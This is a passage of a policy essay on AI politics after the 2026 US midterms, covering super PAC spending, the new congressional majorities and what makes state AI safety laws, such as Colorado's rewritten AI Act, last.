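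Some adverts tied AI to data centres or to party loyalty. In South Carolina, a group supporting Democratic Senate candidates gave the Republican Darline Graham the name "Data Center Darline" and said that data centres were "bankrolling her campaign, so they get no regulations". In Kansas, a conservative group called Alliance for a Better Future promoted AI and warned that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit", as White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. The Kansas advert gave Republican voters a partisan reason to oppose regulation. The lines quoted here don't mention catastrophic risk, though two adverts can't represent a whole year's advertising.

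### The Bores primary

The June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district was the most expensive contest over AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge gives a slightly lower combined figure of $21.3 million. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

Bores, an author of the RAISE Act, lost his race for Congress to Lasher after Leading the Future campaigned against him. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show that Democratic voters rejected the cause. It also doesn't show that the attacks on Bores worked, because he had more AI money behind him than against him, and Lasher had the support of Jerrold Nadler, the retiring incumbent he once worked for.

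The money may have mattered more to politicians who were watching. A state legislator thinking of sponsoring a frontier bill now knows it could bring millions of dollars in attacks. But Doug Fiefia, who sponsored Utah's frontier bill against the wishes of the White House, beat an incumbent in a Republican primary the same month. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that AI super PACs on both sides also spent in state elections. State legislators write most AI laws, and their races cost far less than congressional ones, so the same money could have more effect on them.

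### Close races in November

The table gives seven closely watched contests in which one or both networks spent money. The figures come from Sataua and White.

| Contest | Leading the Future | Public First | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | For Darline Graham (R), $4.8 million, including a pro-data-centre committee | – | Annie Andrews (D) |
| Montana 1st district | For Aaron Flint (R), $590,000 | – | Sam Forstag (D) |
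| North Carolina 1st district | For Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary, $509,000 | – | Don Davis (D) |
| Florida 25th district | For Jared Moskowitz (D), $260,000 | For Scott Singer (R), $857,000 | Jared Moskowitz (D) |
| Colorado 8th district | – | Against Gabe Evans (R), $600,000 | Manny Rutinel (D) |
| Alabama 2nd district | – | For Rhett Marques (R) in his primary, $960,000 | Shomari Figures (D) |
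| Nebraska Senate | – | For Pete Ricketts (R) in his primary, about $263,000 | Pete Ricketts (R) |

Leading the Future was on the winning side in one of its four contests and Public First in two of its four. Party explains these results better than AI policy does. Democrats won every race in the table except Nebraska's, where the main challenger was an independent. In Florida, Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, backed the winning Democrat, and Public First, which wants safeguards, backed the losing Republican.

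The South Carolina race is the strongest evidence that AI affected votes. Andrews built a website around the "Data Center Darline" nickname and won 51.1 to 46.7 percent in a usually safe Republican state. But she also campaigned on the cost of living, health care and ending a war. Democrats also won a Senate seat in Kansas, for the first time since 1932, and AI groups had spent only $81,000 there.

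Observers disagree about how much AI mattered nationally. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that anger over data centres helped Democrats win. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) notes that AI was rarely the main campaign issue. Both can be right if data centres influenced some voters who already disliked the party in power.

Local referendums are better evidence of what voters wanted, because they separated the issue from candidates and parties. Voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. But places that hold such votes probably have more opposition than average, and the measures were not about the safety of AI models.

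### The new Democratic majorities

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (2026) reports that they had won at least 220 of the 435 House seats by early November 4. They will have 56 Senate seats, so they will need four Republicans to end debate on most bills, and President Trump can veto what they pass.

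The change therefore helps Democrats more in blocking bills than in passing them. If their leaders oppose a moratorium on state AI laws, they can keep it off the floor, whereas in 2025 opponents had to remove it from a bill that Republican leaders wanted. It could still return as part of a larger package. Trump could refuse to sign a defence or spending bill unless it preempted state AI laws, and Democratic leaders would then have to decide whether to give up those laws to get the bill signed.

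In September, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries called for "decisive action now" to slow AI development, as ABC News reported in *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026). Two days later, Republican Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies "don't need the government to tell them to slow it down", according to NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). He warned that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium on development.

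Since the election, Democrats have been preparing bills on electricity prices near data centres and on product liability for AI companies, according to a Reuters report cited in *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation* (Wilkins, 2026). Both subjects appeal to groups outside the AI safety movement. A liability law could also make developers more careful about severe harms, but a law on electricity prices would do nothing about them.

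Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat who hopes to chair the House Science Committee, promised "responsible regulations" while "fostering innovation". That is more cautious than Jeffries' call for a slowdown, and she opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. A Democratic committee chair therefore won't necessarily defend state frontier AI laws.

Democrats also won the governorships of Texas and Ohio, which ends Republican trifectas there and gives Democrats the power to veto bills. Denford and colleagues had found that AI bills tended to stall in some Republican-leaning states with a Democratic governor. Texas may now find it harder to pass a law like its 2025 ban on AI that encourages self-harm, even if the parties agree on the text.

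### Legislators who are leaving

Marsha Blackburn, whose withdrawal sank the 2025 compromise on state AI laws, announced in August 2025 that she would run for governor of Tennessee. Her Senate term lasts until January 2031, so if she became governor, her seat would be filled by gubernatorial appointment until the next regular November election. A Republican appointee could share Blackburn's views on protecting children and musicians without having sponsored the main bills on either subject. That senator would have less personal reason to reject a weak compromise and less standing to persuade colleagues to oppose it.

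Susan Collins, who co-sponsored the amendment to remove the moratorium, lost to Democrat Troy Jackson. Thom Tillis, who cast the only vote against removing it, did not seek re-election, and Democrat Roy Cooper won his seat. Dick Durbin, who introduced the AI LEAD Act with Josh Hawley, is retiring, so Hawley will need a new Democratic partner if he wants to reintroduce the bill. Democrat Juliana Stratton will succeed Durbin. In the House, Marjorie Taylor Greene, the Republican who regretted voting for the moratorium, resigned in January 2026.

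The other Republican senators who may have firmly opposed the moratorium (Hawley, Rand Paul, Ron Johnson, Kevin Cramer and Jerry Moran) all have terms that run beyond January. Democrats need only four votes, but senators who opposed a federal ban on state laws would not necessarily support new federal rules.

The election also removed Republicans who agreed with AI sceptics on some subjects. Jon Husted of Ohio had sponsored a bill to keep consumers from paying for data centres' grid upgrades. Sceptical groups nevertheless spent more against him than against any other candidate, according to Rouhandeh, and he lost to Democrat Sherrod Brown. Defeating such senators may produce a more favourable majority but leave fewer Republicans willing to help it reach 60 votes.

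Republican supporters of preemption will also lose committee chairs. Ted Cruz will no longer chair the Senate Commerce Committee, and Maria Cantwell, who led the Democratic opposition to his moratorium, is in line to replace him. Brett Guthrie will no longer chair the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

### Parties in government and opposition

A party's attitude to AI may also depend on whether it governs. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) compared governing and opposition parties in 33 national parliaments, including the US House. They collected about 1.5 million speeches from January 2023 to April 2026 and used keyword searches in many languages to find 19,411 that might concern AI. A language model then identified 5,317 that connected AI or automation to work.

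The model also labelled whether each speech presented AI as a threat, an opportunity or both, and which responses the speaker favoured. Its input left out the speaker's type of party and whether that party was in government. A human coder checked 538 speeches, and the model's labels for whether a speech was relevant matched the coder's in 97.8 percent of cases. Its labels for threats, opportunities and responses were somewhat less accurate.

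To separate the effect of office from ideology, the researchers estimated models that can be written as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + βG + party type + country + year

Here p is the probability that a speech contains a given theme, such as opportunity, and G is 1 for a governing party and 0 for an opposition party. The coefficient β measures the difference between governing and opposition parties after accounting for party type, country and year.

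Governing parties were somewhat more likely to present AI as an opportunity and to favour investment and adoption. Opposition parties tended more to emphasise threats and favour regulation. This difference was smaller than the one between left and right. About nine in ten radical-left speeches with a clear view of AI described it as a threat to work, while mainstream and radical-right parties mentioned opportunity in more than 80 percent of theirs.

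Chueri and Törnberg suggest that governments emphasise opportunity because they are responsible for growth, public services and national strategy. Their data can't prove that taking office causes the change, because parties that win office may already differ from those that lose, even within the same ideological group. The speeches are also about work, so they barely address catastrophic risk and don't directly address whether state or federal law should govern AI. They also don't show how members voted.

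The method suits American government poorly because the researchers identified governing parties from cabinet records, which would count the president's party as governing even when it lacks a majority in Congress. Republicans also controlled the House throughout the period, so the American speeches can't show how Democrats behave when they control it.

### What this predicts from 2027

If controlling Congress has the same effect as governing, Democrats should become friendlier to AI investment and more open to a national standard that replaces state laws. They would have to answer for lost jobs or investment if companies blamed their bills, and technology shares had already fallen sharply in the days after the election. Democrats were also willing to bargain while still in the minority. Roll Call reported that Lori Trahan co-wrote a draft then that would have overridden state laws on AI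 development for three years.

By the study's definition, however, Democrats will remain in opposition until at least January 2029 because Trump's appointees will still run the executive branch, which implies that they will keep emphasising threats and regulation. Democrats will also have a practical reason to defend state laws, since Trump's appointees would enforce any federal law that replaced those laws. Trahan's revised bill, which she outlined after the election, fits this second prediction because it leaves stronger state laws in place. One legislator's change is weak evidence, especially since many Democrats had opposed her first draft.

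The second prediction also fits Chueri and Törnberg's explanation better, because presidents and governors are more directly responsible for economic growth than most legislators. Democratic governors in California, New York and Colorado weakened or vetoed AI bills from legislatures that their own party controlled. Republican governor Ron DeSantis of Florida is an exception, since he pushed for AI rules that the state's Republican House speaker blocked.

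Democrats' commitment to state laws would be tested more strongly if they won the presidency in 2028 and kept Congress. They could then write a federal standard and appoint the people who enforce it. They would have less need for state laws as a check on the federal government, and AI companies would have a stronger case for a single set of rules.

Congressional Republicans will be in the minority but belong to the president's party. The study's pattern suggests that most will keep presenting AI as an opportunity and supporting the White House's case for preemption. Democratic control could still make states' rights more attractive to some of them. A Republican who wanted Congress to override California's rules in 2025 may oppose a Democratic bill that imposes federal audits on companies in Texas. Such Republicans could ask Congress to override strict state laws without replacing them with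 federal duties, as the 2025 moratorium would have done.

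## What makes an AI safety law last

Democrats controlled Colorado's legislature and governorship when the state passed its 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination and when they replaced it two years later. Elections are therefore only one threat to a law. Legislators can also postpone it, remove its main duties or decline to fund its enforcement. A law is durable if it stays in force, funded and enforced after the people who passed it have left office.

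### What happens to laws after they pass

Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* follows federal reforms of taxes, farm subsidies, air travel and other fields after Congress passed them. These reforms were meant to help the general public and had few powerful groups behind them. Kelman, who led one of them, an overhaul of government purchasing, writes in *How to sustain reforms* (2008) that most lost much of their effect. Often this happened without a repeal. Patashnik describes "smothering", in which a law stays on the books while later policies defeat its purpose.

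In his account, reforms last when they change who has a stake in them. He told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, in 2021 that durable laws create groups that support them and lead people or companies to make investments that are hard to reverse. They also tend to divide their opponents or remove the institutions those opponents relied on. He gave less weight to polls taken when a law passes, because voters often know little about a complex law until they have lived with it. Interest groups, by contrast, quickly notice how it helps or hurts them. The large majorities for AI regulation in recent polls are therefore a weak guide to whether a particular law will survive.

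Case studies can't show how often laws fail, but Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed every federal domestic programme created between 1971 and 2003. They found that Congress was most likely to end, restructure or cut a programme when the party balance differed sharply from that of the Congress that created it. According to Patashnik's summary, a programme had a 4 to 5 percent chance of changing form or dying in each of its first ten years, and a 1 percent chance of outright termination. Over a decade, that adds up to a 34 to 40 percent chance of changing form or dying, but only about a 10 percent chance of termination.

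These programmes mostly hand out money, so the figures may not apply to laws that regulate companies. Still, the figures suggest that supporters of an AI law should worry more about changes to its contents than about repeal.

Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead studied a list of major repeals by Congress from 1877 to 2012. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* explains that repeals were most likely when the majority party was ideologically unified and had spent a long time in the minority, as Republicans had when they took control of Congress in 1995. For a majority in that position, the model predicts that a one-standard-deviation rise in unity roughly triples the probability of repeal. Greater unity had no effect for a party that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade.

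Patashnik also cites their finding that a law passed by one party is more likely to be targeted for repeal than one with equal support from both, even if the total vote was the same. Democrats in the next Congress could face this risk if they passed a frontier safety law with the votes of four Republican senators, because most Republicans would not have supported it.

*Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008) examines which significant federal laws Congress later amended. It finds that laws made by diverse coalitions were less durable than laws made by strong, unified ones. Divided government and ideological disagreement between the House and Senate at the time of passage both affected the chance of amendment.

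The two findings are compatible because repeal and amendment are different outcomes. A party that helped write a law has less reason to repeal it, but a compromise leaves each side with something it would like to amend. Maltzman and Shipan also count a law as changed if Congress strengthens it. Neither study measured whether supporters backed the same text for unrelated reasons, a notable feature of AI coalitions.

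### A reform that lasted and one that didn't

Until 1978, a federal agency called the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled which routes American airlines could fly and what they could charge. Congress then deregulated the industry and later abolished the board, which had advocated for the old system. Kelman recounts that competition bankrupted the carriers that had gained most from regulation. New airlines appeared, and companies invested in route networks that suited the new market. Anyone who wanted the old rules back would have faced opposition from most of the industry.

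Congress expanded Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, in 1988 to protect them from very high medical costs. It repealed the expansion 16 months later. IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Sustaining Health Care Reform* explains that older people had to start paying premiums immediately for benefits they would receive later, so the law made payers angry before it had any beneficiaries to support it.

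*Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability* (Patashnik and Weaver, 2020) proposes a checklist of warning signs that a policy may not last. One sign, as Patashnik explained to the Niskanen Center, is that the policy spreads its benefits thinly but imposes large short-term losses on a particular group. Frontier safety laws partly fit this description. Everyone gains a little from a lower risk of catastrophe, but nobody can point to the disaster that an audit prevented, and a few companies pay for the audit. The cost is small for those companies, however, so they have less reason to fight the laws than older people had to fight the Medicare surtax in 1989.

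Even a law with organised beneficiaries can fail. A writer for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that companies receiving clean-energy subsidies under the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act defended the subsidies vocally but couldn't save them. Congress ended many of them in the same 2025 package from which the Senate had removed the AI moratorium. Democrats had passed the subsidies without any Republican votes, so this case also fits Ragusa and Birkhead's findings on party. Congress also greatly expanded public benefits during the Covid pandemic, then rolled back nearly all of the expansion even though recipients were largely satisfied.

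### Colorado's AI Act from 2024 to 2026

Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, a Democrat, was the main architect of Colorado's AI Act. He and his colleagues narrowed it considerably before passage because of pressure from technology companies, according to CAID's *State Spotlight* (2026), a review of the state's AI bills. The act still required companies that build or use "high-risk" systems to assess risks and protect against discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026).

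Almost immediately afterwards, Polis, Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser, whose office was responsible for enforcing the law, signed a letter promising to revise it, according to The Colorado Sun (2026). Because the governor, the sponsor and the enforcer had all promised changes, companies had a good reason not to spend money complying with the existing version.

Legislators failed to agree on a revision in their regular 2025 session. In a special session that August, they only delayed the start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. Polis then convened a working group that included consumer groups, hospitals, school districts, technology companies and venture capitalists. The group unanimously backed a replacement on March 17, 2026, though Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) notes that the group's members thought the proposal needed more work.

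The resulting bill, SB 189, appeared on May 1 and passed less than two weeks later, by 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate. x.AI had challenged the 2024 law in federal court. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that Weiser confirmed after the lawsuit that he would not enforce the 2024 law that summer.

Opponents of the 2024 law gained a lot from its replacement, SB 189. The new law dropped the duty to prevent discrimination and the requirement for impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Developers must explain their systems to the companies that use them, but no longer have to give the attorney general an in-depth account. Until 2030, companies that break the rules have 60 days to fix the problem. The start date moved again, to January 2027, more than two and a half years after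 Polis signed the original law.

Consumers kept some protection. A person who loses a job or a loan in a decision involving AI can correct false data and ask for human review. The working group had proposed giving companies 90 days to fix violations, so business groups didn't get everything they might have hoped for.

None of the main consumer or labour groups tried to defeat the replacement, but their enthusiasm varied. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) lists no one who testified against the bill at its first committee hearing. The ACLU of Colorado, a disability-rights coalition and the teachers' union supported it. Consumer Reports, two labour organisations and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce asked for amendments, though TSS Colorado's *AI bill heads to governor with bipartisan backing* counts the chamber among the bill's supporters.

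The state AFL-CIO was the most reluctant. Its director told a House committee that the bill might be "the best we can do right now" but did not properly protect workers. He and others had unsuccessfully asked for the 60-day grace period to be removed. Yet the federation's legislative director, speaking for an alliance of labour and consumer groups, called the bill "a good first step" because it offered a way to hold developers accountable for discrimination.

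Representative Javier Mabrey, a Democrat, voted for SB 189 because he thought some regulation was better than none. He wants consumers to be able to sue and promised to return with a stronger bill in 2027. Republican Senator Mark Baisley, one of the legislature's firmest opponents of regulation, praised the bill because industry leaders "can live with this". Legislators with such different aims can agree on a bill that requires companies to notify consumers, but Mabrey's next proposal will probably divide them.

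Research on changes of party control explains little of what happened to Colorado's 2024 law, since Democrats never lost power there. Patashnik's account fits better. Nobody had yet received a notice or won a case under the law, so it had no beneficiaries who would feel its loss. Its opponents had not lost influence either, and the Colorado Technology Association, a trade group, remained central to the negotiations throughout.

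### The European Union's delay

The European Union also postponed major AI duties before companies had to follow them. Its AI Act became law in 2024, and most of the rules on high-risk systems, such as hiring software, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of changes to several digital laws. It would delay the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

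In May 2026, EU bodies reached a political agreement on a delay, according to Goodwin. Such an agreement takes effect only after the European Parliament and the member states' governments formally approve it.

Europe's postponement is milder than Colorado's revision because it leaves the duties in the law. But it gives opponents more time to remove them, and no one benefits from them in the meantime. The delay mainly affected duties that had not yet taken effect, whereas the EU's rules for developers of general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots, had begun to apply in August 2025. This is some evidence that taking effect quickly protects a law, though the Commission also argued that technical standards for the high-risk rules weren't ready.

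### A test for the existing AI laws

A state AI law is more likely to last if an organised group benefits from it, companies have invested in complying, its funding is secure and a capable body enforces it. It also helps if Congress is unlikely to preempt the law and if legislators of both parties support the AI provision itself, not just a package that contains it. The ratings below are judgements based on what each law requires and who has supported it.

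| Condition | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Companion chatbot laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organised beneficiaries | Weak: advocacy groups defend it, but few people gain directly | Weak: same problem | Moderate: auditors gain business from 2028 | Strong: parents' groups |
| Compliance investment | Moderate: in force since January 2026, but documents are cheap | Weak so far: starts in January 2027 and overlaps with California's law | Weak so far: audits start in 2028 | Moderate: companies have to change their products |
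| Secure funding | Weak: depends on the state budget | Strong: developers pay the office's costs | Moderate: developers pay fees and hire the auditors | Varies: lawsuits by users in California need little state money |
| Enforcing body | Moderate: attorney general | Strong: a dedicated office that can write rules | Moderate: attorney general, helped by audit reports | Varies: injured users can sue in California |
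| Safety from preemption | Weak | Weak | Weak | Moderate: recent federal proposals spare many child-safety rules |
| Support from both parties | Weak: the Senate vote may have nearly followed party lines | Unclear | Moderate: almost unanimous, but Democrats controlled the result | Strong: states run by either party have passed them |

Chatbot laws have the best overall prospects of lasting. Among the three frontier safety laws, New York's has the strongest administration, but its office and source of fees would be of little use if Congress preempted the law. Preemption could end the central duties of all three frontier laws at once, so allies who can influence Congress matter more to their survival than money or staff. The frontier laws have fewer such allies than the chatbot laws do.

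A change of party control is a smaller threat to AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, where Democrats hold large majorities. Colorado's experience suggests that the threat in these states may come from Democratic governors instead. That risk is low in California for now, since Governor-elect Becerra plans to work on stronger rules.

Illinois could come closest to repeating what happened with the airlines. Its audit requirement will create paid work for accounting and testing firms, which would lose money if the state dropped it. The companies' promises under the White House Accord could create that work well before Illinois requires it. But auditors would not necessarily defend the Illinois law. They would benefit even more from a federal law requiring two audits a year, and they could support one even if it overrode state laws.

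Compliance spending is also a weaker protection for AI safety laws than it was in the airline industry. A developer can stop publishing a safety framework at almost no cost, whereas an airline can't easily abandon a route network. But companies that already meet California's rules have less to gain from repeal, and they may want their competitors to bear the same costs.

### Whether mixed coalitions are sturdier

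Diverse coalitions could help AI safety laws last. A law supported only out of fear of catastrophe may lose that support after several years without one. If parents, unions and defenders of state authority also want the law, there will still be reasons to keep it when one concern fades. Yandle made a similar argument about bootleggers and Baptists.

Suppose a law has three groups of supporters, and each has a 20 percent chance of withdrawing over the next decade, independently of the others. A law backed by only one such group would keep its protection 80 percent of the time.

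| How many of the three groups must stay | Chance that the law survives |
|---|---|
| Any one | 99 percent |
| Any two | 90 percent |
| All three | 51 percent |

A mixed coalition protects a law much better than a single group does if any one member can defend it alone, but much worse if every member is needed. The American system often helps defenders because a repeal has to get past the same gatekeepers as any other bill, so one committee chair or governor who still values the law can be enough to stop it. In the US Senate, 41 senators can block a repeal that isn't part of a budget reconciliation bill.

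Inaction favored the defenders of Colorado's 2024 law, which would have taken effect on June 30 if the legislature had done nothing. But they could not use this advantage well, because the governor and the law's own sponsor wanted changes, and a law does little for its supporters if the attorney general won't enforce it.

The calculation also assumes that groups leave independently, but opponents can try to win over several at once with concessions. The Blackburn–Cruz compromise of 2025, for example, offered exemptions to both child-safety campaigners and musicians. A court ruling against a law would also defeat all its supporters at once, whatever their reasons for wanting it.

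An AI safety law is more likely to last if the groups behind it want the same provision. If people who fear a catastrophe and people who distrust technology companies both want yearly audits, as they may in Illinois, removing the audits would anger both groups. When each group wants a different part of the bill, opponents can keep the popular part and drop the rest, as A and B did in the voting example when they repealed the AI rules. After Utah's HB 286 stalled, for example, Republican leaders advanced a separate chatbot bill without the frontier rules.

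A broad coalition can't save a law that fails in practice. *Intensity, Geography, and Time* (Mayhew and Yan, 2025) compares Prohibition with two other laws that provoked major repeal campaigns. The Eighteenth Amendment, which banned the production and sale of alcohol, did not begin as a party measure, and constitutional amendments are the hardest laws to repeal. The country still repealed it in 1933, 14 years after ratification. Opponents in Congress had argued mainly that nobody could enforce it. Frontier AI laws could face the same complaint if a company with an approved safety framework caused a disaster, though such a disaster might also build support for stricter rules.

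Maltzman and Shipan's results suggest a more limited argument for mixed coalitions, that diverse support may keep some law in place but leave its contents open to change. In Colorado, civil-rights groups, unions and businesses ended up supporting the same replacement law, which still covers automated decisions but drops the duty that was the original law's main purpose.

### Whether an AI law should stay the same

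An AI safety law can fail even if nobody amends it. As developers learn to build more capable models with less computing power, a dangerous model could fall below the computing threshold in the frontier safety laws. The laws would remain in force but not cover the risk that legislators had in mind. Mayhew and Yan write that an act of Congress "can be just a first draft", and state legislators writing laws about a new technology have even more reason to expect revisions.

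California and New York have different ways of keeping their AI safety laws up to date. SB 53 directs the California Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, but the legislature has to adopt them. New York's office can add reporting requirements without new legislation, which is faster and avoids reopening the whole law to amendments sought by companies that want to weaken it.

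Rule-making can also weaken a law. In Colorado, the attorney general must write rules on the new disclosures by January 1, 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* (2026). TSS Colorado reports that several technology and business groups plan to raise their remaining objections during that process. Rule-making attracts much less public attention than a vote, so it favours groups that can pay lawyers to take part. Legislators can limit this risk by writing the basic duties into the statute, such as publishing a framework and reporting incidents, and letting regulators adjust only technical details.

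An expiry date would force legislators to review a law, but it suits some AI laws better than others. In 2021 Patashnik advised Democrats to put short time limits on programmes whose beneficiaries would fight for renewal, and to make those with scattered beneficiaries as permanent as possible. By that reasoning, legislators could let rules on companion chatbots expire after a few years, because parents would demand new ones. Frontier safety rules should have no expiry date, because far fewer people would notice if they lapsed.
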